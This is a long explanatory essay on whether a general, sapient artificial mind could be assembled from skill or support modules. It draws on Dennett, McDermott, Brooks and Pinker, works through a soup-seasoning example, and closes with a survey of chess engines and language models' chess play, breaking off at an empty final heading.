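# Designing a sapient artificial mind from modules that work in the real world

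## The question and the argument

A modular artificial mind is a proposed machine that would get its general intelligence from separate parts, each with its own job. One that hosts a dinner, for example, might use one part to play chess with a visitor, another to cook, and a third to improvise a joke when the sauce burns. Its designer would keep adding parts until the machine could do roughly what a person can, including think about itself. People have proposed such machines for decades, in books and forum comments, and roboticists have built simpler machines along similar lines.

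Critics usually accept that a mind may well have parts. Their objection is about what happens during the evening, when these activities overlap. The visitor reaches for a glass and nudges a bishop half off its square, and the machine has to decide whether that was a move. The sauce burns because the game ran long, which is not exactly a chess mistake or a cooking mistake. The joke works only if it is about this sauce and this visitor, who may have been losing and may welcome the interruption. A designer who has written "chess", "cooking" and "improvisation" on a diagram has not yet dealt with any of these problems, which critics think are most of the work. The objection has no founding text. It appears in scattered online arguments and borrows from older philosophy of mind, robotics and AI, so any orderly version is a reconstruction.

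### The terms

Sapience and sentience are easy to confuse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* defines sentience as the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain, and sapience as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. The dinner host would be sapient if it could reason, judge and plan across many matters and reason about itself. Whether it would feel anything when the sauce burned is a question about sentience, and as far as anyone knows, a designer could achieve one without the other.

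General intelligence has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI*, which proposes a way to score AI systems, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Bostrom and Yudkowsky put more weight on learning. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human who watches both can learn to do both, whereas Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play checkers. A long enough list of modules might produce generality if generality means doing many things well. But if it means being able to learn skills that nobody put on the list, a longer list does not obviously help, and the host needs a part that acquires new skills.

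A module is a part of a system with its own job, its own inputs and outputs, and limited dependence on the other parts. Usage is looser in practice. The AI researcher Bryson, in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, warns that the meaning varies a great deal within and between those fields. Her main criterion is that each module has a specialised way of representing what it deals with. An interface is the agreed form in which one module passes information to another. For example, a chess program takes a position as input, meaning which piece stands on which square. A vision module watching a real board would have to output exactly that, and the format has no way to record that a visitor knocked the board.

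Real-world conditions are noise, missing information, interruptions, other people, and unforeseen cases. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster, which may catch fire if someone puts cloth in it because its designer pictured only bread. This is tolerable in a toaster, since owners mostly stick to bread, but a machine that cooks in somebody's home would meet situations its designer hadn't pictured on most evenings.

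### Two kinds of module

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between two meanings of "module". A skill module carries out one activity from start to finish, such as playing chess or cooking. A support module, such as vision, memory or language, serves many activities.

Bryson draws much the same line with terms from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* shaped most of the later discussion in psychology. Vertical modules support individual capacities in one domain, and horizontal modules support everything the system does. There is a rough test for human abilities. If people who remember well in one domain remember well in all of them, memory looks horizontal. If skill at mathematics does not predict skill at language, each of those looks vertical. (Fodor did list language among the vertical faculties. In the dinner host it makes more sense as support,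 since the machine would need it for the recipe, the joke and any argument about the bishop.)

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks controlled mobile robots using only vertical modules. Each module was a simple machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Wires let one module monitor, suppress or overwrite another's signals. Brooks at first held that memory, judgement and attention were just descriptions of how the robot behaved and played no part in controlling it.

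Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1985) aimed to cover all of human intelligence and also relied mainly on specialist modules, "agencies" that compete for control. For example, play competes with eating, and if play wins, playing with blocks competes with playing with dolls. But Minsky also gave the agencies a shared memory and added a second "B brain" to monitor the first for redundancy and feedback loops. So even the design that people most often cite in favour of specialist modules has support modules. Nobody had fully built Minsky's design when Bryson surveyed the field some twenty years ago, though graduate students routinely resolved to do so.

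More recent attempts to divide general intelligence into parts tend to support the argument. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell and Kelly of Google DeepMind announced a framework of ten cognitive abilities, including perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* also has ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Both are schemes for measuring systems, not plans for building them. Still, on a list like DeepMind's, the parts are abilities, and a system uses them to do things like play chess and cook.

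The plan therefore depends on the kind of module. Skill modules make a long list of parts, each of which looks manageable because programs can already do things like play chess, and progress means adding one activity after another. The list of support modules is short, but each is a whole research field, and a visitor would not recognise any one of them as doing something. The dinner host comes from the skill-module plan, which is the one critics mostly have in mind.

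### The argument in steps

The case against the skill-module plan goes roughly like this:

1. A general mind needs many skills.
2. Each skill has to work under real-world conditions.
3. A module that carries out a skill under those conditions already needs perception, common sense, and some way to notice and repair its own errors.
4. So either each skill module contains much of a general mind, or the design has assumed the very thing it had to explain.

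If the cooking module can really cook, it can recognise a pan it has never seen, tell from the smell that something is wrong, and decide whether to start again or serve the sauce anyway, given who is waiting and how hungry they are. A designer who has built all these abilities into one module is well on the way to a general mind, without having got there by dividing the problem up. The improvisation module will need many of the same abilities.

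Now suppose the box holds only recipes and timings, and the designer relies on the rest of the system to handle pans, smells and guests. The rest of the system then has to supply the mind, but the designer has only labelled that part of the diagram without explaining how it works. *Dreams of AI Design* makes the same criticism of diagrams that connect labelled boxes with arrows.

*mostly questions about dumb ai kernels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a small core that becomes more intelligent as its builder adds tools, none of which need to be intelligent themselves. It also raises the question of whether the tools could then be removed to find the smallest core that still counts as an AI. The post acknowledges that none of this may be feasible. But something in the core would have to choose the right tool and make sense of the result, so most of what needs explaining is still how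 the core works.

The argument depends most on the step about perception and common sense, which is truer of some skills than others. Brooks's robots got about with modules that were little more than lists of states. Avoiding a wall takes sensing but not much judgement, and telling a well-timed joke presumably takes more. Bryson reports that the quick, simple modules Fodor had in mind were not the norm in AI. She would count the continued success of hand-coded robots in Brooks's tradition as evidence that modules do better when they are more intricate and run all the way from sensing to action. This gives some support to the idea that a skill that works in the world brings its own perception with it, but falls well short of supporting the idea that it brings a whole mind.

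### Somebody needs to talk to it

Commenters set out both sides of the dispute in a LessWrong thread under the post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. The post appeared shortly after the AI start-up Vicarious raised $15 million, when a driverless car was about the most impressive system anyone in the thread could point to. One commenter thought general AI was more likely to grow out of a working driverless car than out of an academic programme. Another objected that narrow AI does not lend itself to gradual improvement, because its builders eventually run into crucial mathematical problems that they cannot solve.

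The answer was to add a parallel module for the new problem and a supervisory module to arbitrate, with a reference to Minsky. The reply was that you would then have separate modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar, "and that's all fine until somebody needs to talk to it". Someone would then have to write a conversation module, and having a self-driving car would not make that easier.

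Conversation is a good example. People talk about driving, guitars, and the pile of small objects that just fell over, so a conversation module needs some grasp of everything the other modules deal with. A supervisor does not help much, because it can choose between modules but cannot supply an ability that none of them has.

The supervisor is also less of an afterthought than the comment suggested. Bryson found that simple autonomous modules tend to interfere with one another, and most modular systems had acquired some form of arbitration. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter who rather liked the idea of a mind with a huge arsenal of techniques guessed that most of the difficulty would lie in balancing their interactions and in finding a data format that could hold all their outputs, which is the interface problem again.

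A better answer gives up on skill modules. In the debate that followed *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a post prompted by DeepMind's go-playing program, one LessWrong commenter agreed that the brain has no start-to-finish mechanism for physics, chemistry or any other task that human ancestors never faced. The commenter thought it plausible that subsystems do fairly narrow subtasks and that a real task uses many of them together. A toolbox is modular in this sense. It holds a saw, a screwdriver and other tools rather than a single tool for building wardrobes, and a wide enough set is sufficient for most furniture.

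This does avoid the dilemma, at least as set out in the numbered steps, which rely on the assumption that each skill module must have its own perception and common sense. If the whole machine shares one vision module, one memory and one way of checking for errors, the chess and cooking modules can both use them, and no single module has to contain a mind.

The remaining part of the objection is narrower but harder to dismiss. A carpenter using a toolbox imagines a wardrobe that does not exist yet and chooses the saw. In a machine, one of the modules has to make that choice, or it has to come about somehow from all of them working together. Recalling a fact or finding the edges in an image looks like a narrow subtask, but it is much less clear that common sense is one.

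### Three questions

People on both sides of these threads tend to answer one question with evidence about another. It helps to ask separately whether a mind made of modules is possible in principle, whether engineers can in practice specify one in advance and build towards it, and whether anyone built the existing general systems that way.

Supporters of the modular approach can point to the human brain as evidence that a modular mind is possible. When the critic in the *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* thread complained about the guitar module, someone answered that human intelligence evolved in exactly this way, as a fish brain with lots of modules haphazardly attached. The neuroscience that Bryson reviews gives some support to a loose version of this claim. Brains have organs and regions with their own specialised processes, but any one task involves many of them, and even the primary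 visual cortex plays a part when people learn to read Braille by touch. That looks more like the toolbox than a set of finished skills. If this is right, people already have some kind of modular mind, so such a mind is possible.

It does not follow that engineers can aim at one. The critic answered the fish example by saying that evolution and human engineers work differently, and that evolution also took three million years. A designer can know what a thing consists of and still have no idea how to specify it. Another commenter had already made this point with Legoland, which is built of stacked bricks but would be hard to arrive at by generalising from one small blue brick.

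The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2024), raises a similar worry in *where the bitter lesson ends* about the "cone guy" in a self-driving car, the hand-engineered part that handles traffic cones. Human DNA contains nothing about cones and people learn about them, so Hotz concludes that a car's code should not mention them either. His advice concerns only what engineers should write in advance, and a system that learns about cones may or may not develop modules.

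Developers trained the most general AI systems of late 2026 on large amounts of data rather than assembling them skill by skill. An early example was DeepMind's Gato, which *Closer to AGI?* (Loukides, 2022) described as one model that could play many games, label images, chat and operate a robot. This history is little evidence about whether a modular mind is possible, but it is better evidence about whether the skill-by-skill plan is practical, since engineers who wanted generality had decades to build it that way and got further by training on large amounts of data.

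## How to tell a designed module from a named one

Every design starts as labelled boxes, so an engineer does nothing wrong by writing "vision" in one of them early on. Critics of the modular plan therefore need a way to tell a module that somebody has designed from one that somebody has only named. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researchers Drew McDermott and Rodney Brooks each offered a test, and their tests sometimes give different results for the same module.

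### Borrowed intelligence

Dennett started from an old worry about explaining the mind. Suppose people see by forming a picture of the world inside their heads. Something in the head then has to look at the picture. If it looks the way a person looks at a photograph, the theory has explained seeing by assuming a little person, which philosophers call a homunculus, who can already see. Giving the homunculus a smaller picture and a smaller homunculus of its own only repeats the problem.

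Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, argued that a theorist who calls some event in the brain a signal or a command takes out "a loan of intelligence", because a command is useless unless something can understand it. The theorist repays the loan by explaining how that understanding works without assuming any further understanding. Dennett did not object to borrowing for a while. He described the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to do without any talk of beliefs or messages, as refusing to borrow at all.

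Functional decomposition, which means explaining an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, is the way to explain the intelligence a theory has assumed in its parts. In *Brainstorms*, a book of essays first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) describes how AI programmers did this. They start with an ability described in ordinary language, such as understanding questions in English, and divide it among several imaginary agents, or homunculi. One recognises that a sentence is a question, one tells subjects from predicates, and one ignores readings that don't matter. These agents are still intelligent, so the programmers keep dividing them until each job is as simple as picking the larger of two numbers. A machine can then do the work, and the theory has no homunculi left in it.

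This works only if the agents at each level are stupider than those above them. Dennett thinks a homunculus is a problem only if it has the whole talent the theorist introduced it to explain, and he counts a committee of ignorant, narrow-minded homunculi as progress. The dinner host's "cooking" box does badly by this standard because it has to be about as clever as the host.

Dennett lists four dangers for anyone who designs a mind from the top down. The designer may give a module miraculous abilities, for instance by requiring it to know more than the system that contains it. The designer may build a module, such as a sentence parser, so that it can never be joined to the rest of the system. The designer may get a module to handle a very small part of its subject, with no way to extend it. Finally, the designer may mistake a quirk of their own solution for something that every mind must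 have.

A design can also rely on unexplained intelligence in the messages between modules. Dennett notes that the rawer the information, the more sophisticated the mechanism that interprets it must be. The pattern of light on a retina needs a sophisticated interpreter, while a simple mechanism can use information that earlier mechanisms have already processed. But simple mechanisms are less versatile, and can't exchange anything like ordinary human conversation. McDermott made fun of the related idea that the rest would be easy if modules could communicate in natural language. A designer who draws an arrow from "cooking" to "improvisation" and expects the two modules to converse hasn't explained the intelligence needed for that communication or the intelligence inside each module.

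Dennett's standard for repayment is a program that runs. He says a computer is a stricter test than any human critic, and if the program works, the homunculi are gone. But people can still disagree about what a working program does. Dennett's example is Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved coloured blocks around an imaginary table and answered questions about what it had done. Asked "why" repeatedly, it explained one move with "because you asked me to". Winograd had written that whole sentence in advance for such occasions. A child who gave that answer could presumably also have said "because I felt like it", and would know the difference between a request and an order. Dennett didn't blame Winograd, who had been open about which answers were canned and whose real achievement was a program that could take directions, plan and keep track of changes. But the stored sentence was not evidence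 that SHRDLU understood requests.

### Taking the names away

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized "wishful mnemonics", labels that describe what a programmer would like a piece of code to do. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) gives the central passage, as quoted by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. McDermott argues that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is presumed to be begging the question until he shows otherwise, and may mislead himself more than anyone. He says the researcher should call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince people that it does some part of understanding.

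Labels like G0034 are gensyms, meaningless names that the programming language Lisp can generate automatically. McDermott also tried them on a program that represented happiness by linking the word HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with an arrow marked IS-A. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

Yudkowsky restated the test in *Truly Part of You* by replacing every name at once. An expression like G1071(G1072, G1073) might concern happiness, apples or hamburgers, and nobody could tell which. He wrote, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." His harder test is whether a system could recover a piece of knowledge after somebody deleted it. A program that merely stores the fact that seven plus six is thirteen needs a human to type it in again. Somebody who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognise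 another beaver whatever people call it, but somebody who has only heard facts about beavers may not.

Scrambling the names in a program doesn't change how it runs. If every name in a chess program were replaced with a gensym, a patient reader could still watch what G0034 does to the board and work out that it lists the legal moves. The reader can recover the name because the workings behind it are still there. The dinner host's diagram has no workings behind its labels, so without them the boxes and arrows could equally well describe a hospital or a submarine.

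### Robots that had to work

Brooks thought that designers should test each part by having it do something. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) says that AI designers of his day divided intelligence into information-processing modules, and that their systems did nothing until many of these were combined. A weak module could therefore go unnoticed for years while others were unfinished. Brooks wanted each layer of a robot to connect sensing to action by itself, and he wanted the designer to get it working in the real world before adding another on top. *Intelligence without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) argues that building a complete working system at every step tests both the parts and their interfaces, and that with anything less researchers can fool themselves.

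Brooks had in mind programs like SHRDLU. Many researchers of the 1960s and 1970s worked in a "blocks world", a table of simple shapes that the program knew completely. In the 1991 paper, Brooks argued that the researchers had done the hard part themselves. He discussed a classic puzzle in which a hungry person has to reach bananas hanging from the ceiling. Instead of a photograph of the room, the program received a few facts about a person, a chair and some bananas, including that a person can stand on a chair. Picking those facts out of everything in the room is most of the problem, and the program only had to search a short list of possible actions. The description also suited only one task. Brooks pointed out in 1990 that a program deciding whether the bananas were rotten would need quite a different one.

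His own robots got no such help. The bottom layer of the first, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the sum. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurry away. A separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front. A second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added that to the pushes. A third looked for distant places to head for. It had to keep checking the robot's actual movement and correcting for it, because the bottom layer went on dodging obstacles.

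Herbert was a more ambitious robot that wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Fifteen behaviours controlled its arm, and its behaviour modules sent each other no messages. Brooks's slogan was "The world is its own best model", and Herbert's modules also used the world as their interface. A laser system lined the robot up with a can but didn't notify the arm. Instead, the arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke a beam between them. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the fingers gripped it and the arm pulled back, just as if the robot had found the can.

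Critics often complained that robots like these couldn't do some particular thing, and Brooks's group sometimes responded by building one that could. Map-making, for example, seemed to require a central store of data. The robot Toto made maps without one by assigning a small module to each landmark it recognised and linking the modules of neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button for a destination, activation spread from that landmark's module through the links and guided the robot there.

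Brooks listed several problems his method had not solved, including getting more than about a dozen behaviour modules to cooperate, combining information from several senses when a task requires it, and automating the construction of modules and their interfaces. He also conceded that nothing guarantees in advance that simple behaviours will add up to a useful one. A dinner host would need far more than a dozen modules, so Brooks's successes are little evidence of whether his method could produce a host.

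He was optimistic because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move about and sense their surroundings, but very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that language and expertise must be fairly simple once the rest is in place. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature can do without concepts. Kirsh seems to be right about the dinner, since it is hard to say what sensor would detect that a guest is only being polite about the soup.

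A module can also be tested in the real world without a robot. Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposes operating systems and databases as test environments, which are real and cheaper to experiment in. A program that manages files for actual users encounters plenty of mess that no researcher arranged. The important part of Brooks's test seems to be that the designer hasn't cleaned up the input first.

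### Seasoning the soup

Seasoning soup to taste is a small job that a designer might first divide into four parts: taste the soup, work out what it lacks, add that, and stop when it is right. A machine could not yet do any of these, though a cook could, so the designer has to divide them again.

| Part | What it divides into | Could an engineer build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taste the soup | Take a sample, let it cool, measure salt by electrical conductivity | Yes |
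| | Notice anything else that is wrong with it | Only a name |
| Work out what it lacks | Subtract the measured salt from a target and multiply by the weight of the soup | Yes |
| | Choose the target for these guests | Only a name |
| | Tell whether a dull soup needs salt, lemon or more time | Only a name |
| Add it | Weigh out the salt, drop it in, stir | Yes |
| Stop when it is right | Measure again and compare with the target | Yes |
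| | Recognise that the soup is good | Only a name |

The parts that an engineer could build make a complete machine. Say the pot holds 2 kilograms of soup with 0.6 per cent salt, and the target is 0.9 per cent. The soup needs another 3 grams per kilogram, or 6 grams in all. Since the machine can't take salt out, it adds 4 grams, stirs, measures and then adds the rest. Every step is simple enough to meet Dennett's requirement that no intelligence be left unexplained, so the design fully explains how the machine brings soup to 0.9 per cent salt.

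The recipe called for something else, and the designer chose the figure of 0.9 per cent, doing for the soup what the blocks-world researchers did for the bananas. If the chess game runs on and the pot simmers until a quarter of its weight has boiled away, the same 18 grams of salt are now in 1.5 kilograms of soup, which makes 1.2 per cent. The machine hit its target, but the soup is too salty. To avoid this, the machine would have to know when people are going to eat, and it might also need to know that the bread is salty or that one guest has high blood pressure. The designer can add boxes for all of these, but a box labelled "know the guests" is the kind of part Dennett warned about, because its job is much bigger than seasoning soup.

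McDermott's renaming separates the rows of the table quite well. The calculation of missing salt might become G0413 = (G0410 − G0411) × G0409. A reader who finds that G0411 comes from a probe in the pot and G0409 from a scale, and that the result goes to a salt dispenser, will soon work out what G0413 is for. If "recognise that the soup is good" becomes G0414, the reader has no formula, inputs or outputs from which to work out its purpose.

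Brooks would presumably test the salt machine in real kitchens before anyone worked on the guests. Noodles would foul the probe, which the original diagram doesn't account for. Conductivity also changes with temperature, so a sample that hadn't cooled enough would give the wrong reading. By the end of testing, the designer would have a dull but useful machine and a much better understanding of soup.

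The designer could also fill some of the empty rows without dividing them further. For example, they could build a working "Recognise that the soup is good" component by taking measurements from thousands of soups, asking people to rate each one, and training a neural network to predict the ratings.

### Pinker's superpower

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar complaint about a whole mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's argument in July 2022, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compares superintelligence to a comic-book superpower. Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, super-speed and so on, and would recognise Superman on sight, but that doesn't mean some advanced physiology produces everything on the list. Engineers build machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology.

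Pinker's target there was superintelligence, and he readily defended IQ as a measure of differences between people. The LessWrong post *steven pinker on chatgpt and agi feb 2023* (2023) quotes remarks from February 2023 in which he went further. He called the idea incoherent, like a "general machine", and described real intelligence as a set of algorithms for particular problems in particular kinds of worlds. This is oddly close to the skill-module picture of a mind. Pinker accepts the collection of special-purpose devices but doubts that together they make anything general.

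Aaronson replied that recognising something is different from being able to build it. If people would know a superintelligence when they saw it, the idea is coherent, and the dispute is about what physics and engineering allow. Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain is near the limit of what is possible, since the width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget constrained it, and evolution did not select it for skill at algebraic number theory.

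Pinker replied that people in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which never arrived. He added that AI still seemed "years if not decades away" from driving better than people, even though driving is a simple goal. Aaronson thought the best driverless cars were already close. Pinker's driving example looks weaker now, since Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities.

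Aaronson also answered with an imaginary 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and ordering food, and asks why anyone would expect a single invention to do all that. The sceptic could fairly have warned engineers that each function would be hard to build, but it wouldn't have followed that the device made no sense.

The imagined sceptic is a useful warning for critics of modular minds. The computer's absurd list of uses did turn out to have a single mechanism behind it, a machine that can follow any program stored in it, but nobody could have learned that from the list. So a list of abilities without a stated mechanism is good evidence that its writer hasn't found one, but poor evidence that none exists.

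### Unfinished, impossible and unexplained

The same goes for Dennett's loans. An unpaid loan shows that a design is unfinished, as most designs are most of the time. A critic who moves from "nobody has explained how this box works" to "nobody could" needs a further argument. Some philosophical critics do think the loan can never be repaid. Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, argues that Dennett's method fails to get rid of the homunculus, and that neuroscientists take its place when they interpret the signals of nerve cells. This would be a serious problem for Dennett's theory of mind if it were right, but it would matter less to an engineer, whose salt machine works regardless of who counts as reading the probe.

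Dennett himself came to doubt that the picture was so tidy. In a 1986 passage, he wrote that systems designed all the way down have too much intelligence in their lower levels, whereas nature gets flexibility from a great deal of wasteful activity that has no purpose at first and later finds one or more modest roles. He later returned to the passage and credited Douglas Hofstadter with pointing out that there are very different ways to get homunculi to do a larger job. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still thought the decomposition basically right but regretted the word "committee" because it suggests clear reporting lines. He now pictured neurons competing for energy and influence.

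Gesell and De Brigard (2018) see a tension between explaining what neurons do and explaining what the mind does. If neurons themselves behave like agents with aims, it is unclear how the two kinds of explanation will fit together. A mind could then have parts without having a separate part for each ability we can name, and a designer might spend a long time looking for a component that doesn't exist.

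The trained soup-taster is the most awkward case, because the tests give different results. If it works in real kitchens, it passes Brooks's test, which doesn't require an explanation. One of his own robots could follow a pink plastic flamingo or a rubbish bin on a string, although nothing in its program corresponded to an object. McDermott's renaming test is hard to apply, because a network consists of millions of numbers that never had names. The wishful naming happens afterwards, when somebody labels the whole network "taste".

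Strictly by Dennett's standard, the homunculi are gone here too, because the program runs on nothing but multiplication and addition. But it may be that nobody can divide "recognise that the soup is good" into simpler jobs and identify which numbers are involved in each. In that case, the engineer has a working program but the theorist still has to explain how it recognises good soup.

The engineer will notice the difference when the input is unusual. The designer of the salt machine can say in advance what will cause a wrong reading, such as a hot sample or a noodle on the probe. The designer of the trained taster knows how well it did on the soups that people rated, but can only guess how it will do on an unfamiliar soup such as gazpacho.

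## Chess and improvisation as modules

The dinner host's diagram gives chess and improvisation boxes of the same size, but the two activities have little in common. Chess has a short, complete set of rules, and both players can see the whole position. Someone improvising a scene, a tune or a substitute for a rolling pin has no complete set of rules and can only guess at much of the situation, including what other people have in mind. Comparing the two is a good way to find out what makes a module easy to specify.

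### How a chess engine works

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which examines engines written by AI coding agents, describes the standard design as a pipeline of well-defined components. One component stores the board, another lists the legal moves, and a third scores positions. A search procedure uses all three to look ahead.

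The search explores a tree of possible games by trying each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, until it reaches a depth limit. It can't follow most games to the end, so it scores the positions at the limit by how good they are for the engine and passes the scores back up the tree by the minimax rule. Under this rule, a position gets the highest score among the positions reachable in one move if it is the engine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

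Suppose the engine can either make a quiet move or take a pawn with its queen. After the quiet move, the opponent's two replies lead to positions worth +0.3 and +0.2, measured in pawns. After the capture, one reply leads to +1, but the other traps the queen and leads to −8. A sensible opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine, so the quiet move is worth +0.2 and the capture −8, and the engine plays the quiet move.

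A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the search skip most positions. Once the search has found the reply that traps the queen, it can ignore all other replies to the capture, because none of them could make the capture better than the quiet move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means scoring roughly 1.8 billion positions. With pruning, a search that always tries the best moves first scores about 86,000.

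The score comes from an evaluation function. A simple one counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then adjusts for things like an exposed king. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) recounts how evaluation functions changed. Deep Blue used a complicated one written by hand. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network that had learned entirely by playing against itself, and it surpassed the best handwritten engines.

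AlphaZero's network produces two things for each position: an estimate of who will win, and a probability for each legal move that reflects how promising it looks. The search uses these to decide where to spend its time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is a constant. At first P matters most. As n grows, the second term shrinks and Q takes over, so a move that looked good but keeps turning out badly gets less attention. The engine finally plays the move it has tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which gives the next search better guesses to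 start from.

A handwritten chess engine easily passes the tests for a designed module. It breaks down into arithmetic, as Dennett required, and a programmer can check some of its parts separately. Programmers test the list of legal moves by counting every sequence of moves up to a certain length and comparing the count with published totals. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. A mistake in how pawns capture produces the wrong total. Programmers have no similar table of correct answers for testing a module that improvises jokes.

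### What the engine leaves to other people

A chess engine assumes that the board it receives is correct, that both sides will make legal moves, that the opponent wants to play, and that there is a reason to play. In computer chess, other software or a person takes care of these things, but a robot sitting opposite a dinner guest has to deal with all four itself.

The usual text format for a chess position records where the pieces are, whose turn it is and which castling moves are still available. (Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player who has already moved the king may not do it.) A robot can't get all of this from a camera image, because the board looks the same after the king has moved and come back, so it also has to remember the game. It has to read all 64 squares correctly too, and even a small error rate on each square leads to a much larger chance of misreading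 the board.

A chess engine outputs a move, so it has no good way to report that the board looks wrong. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, could say so. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test with 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, where the correct response was to decline to give a score. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly described what was wrong with the board but scored it anyway.

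Besides nudging a bishop, visitors do other things that the robot could mistake for a move. They straighten pieces, hover over them, and change their minds with a finger still on a piece. Dinner guests are more likely to say "sorry" than to announce that they are only adjusting a piece, as tournament players do.

A standard chess engine plays to win, which may be a poor way to entertain a guest who has just learned the rules. Bhaskar and colleagues mention a gentler alternative called Maia, a family of engines trained to predict the moves that people of a given strength would make. Somebody still has to choose the strength to suit the guest.

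At the Moscow Open in July 2022, a chess robot injured a child without making any mistake at chess. Its arm seized its seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it, and adults had to pull the boy free. Russian chess officials explained that he had started his reply before the arm had finished its turn, which the safety rules forbade. That was probably true, but it is an odd defence of a machine built to play against the public. The designers had simplified the robot's environment by requiring people to wait, which left it unsafe when a child in a hurry moved early.

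### Language models at the board

General language models can talk to the guest, discuss the bread and explain castling. But for years they had trouble making legal moves, which is trivial for chess engines.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between players' ratings matters. According to a rule of thumb in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about two games in three, and one rated 400 points above should win about ten in eleven.

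In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had dozens of models play against a very weak program that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves at any time. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning still lost 71.9% of their games by breaking the instructions, for instance by repeatedly giving an invalid move. Reasoning models lost 24.4% that way. Only one, OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, won every game.

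Some of these failures had little to do with chess. *ChessArena* (2025) counts illegal moves separately from answers in the wrong format. In one setting, 51.1% of o3's answers had the wrong format and only 1.6% were illegal moves. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model trained for chess, made illegal moves 30.7% of the time without a list of legal moves and 0.2% of the time with one. This supports using modules, since a few hundred lines of ordinary code supplied the legal moves that the network could not reliably identify itself.

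Google's Kaggle platform held a public chess contest between language models in August 2025, with text input only and no tools. Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that all four matches on the first day ended 4–0. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 also won the final 4–0, against xAI's Grok 4. Chessdom gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, which is the level of decent club players.

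The platform's later results come from many more games. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models played 40 games without a list of legal moves, and a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Among models available in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, almost 400 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models were roughly level in the opening, but the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game, when players can no longer rely on moves they have seen before.

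By November 2026 the best general models played at the level of strong amateurs and rarely broke the rules. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that uses the scale of a popular chess site, gives these figures:

| Model | Rating | Games | Legal at first attempt | Chance of an illegal attempt in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% | 8% |
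| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% | 52% |

The last column is calculated by treating each move as an independent risk. For GPT-6 Astra it is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 0.18. A model on this leaderboard gets a second try after an illegal first attempt, but a chess engine's figure would be zero.

The ratings are rough. Several rest on a dozen games, and the test conditions matter a great deal. The leaderboard rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587 with high reasoning effort, while Bhaskar and colleagues, who also used high effort and tied their ratings to the same site, put it at 2071. Chess strength also does not follow general ability very closely. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no step-by-step reasoning, is rated 1643 on the leaderboard, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. The original GPT-4, also from 2023, is rated 6. A program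 that moves at random is rated 400 because it never forfeits a game by breaking the rules.

### Scattered pieces

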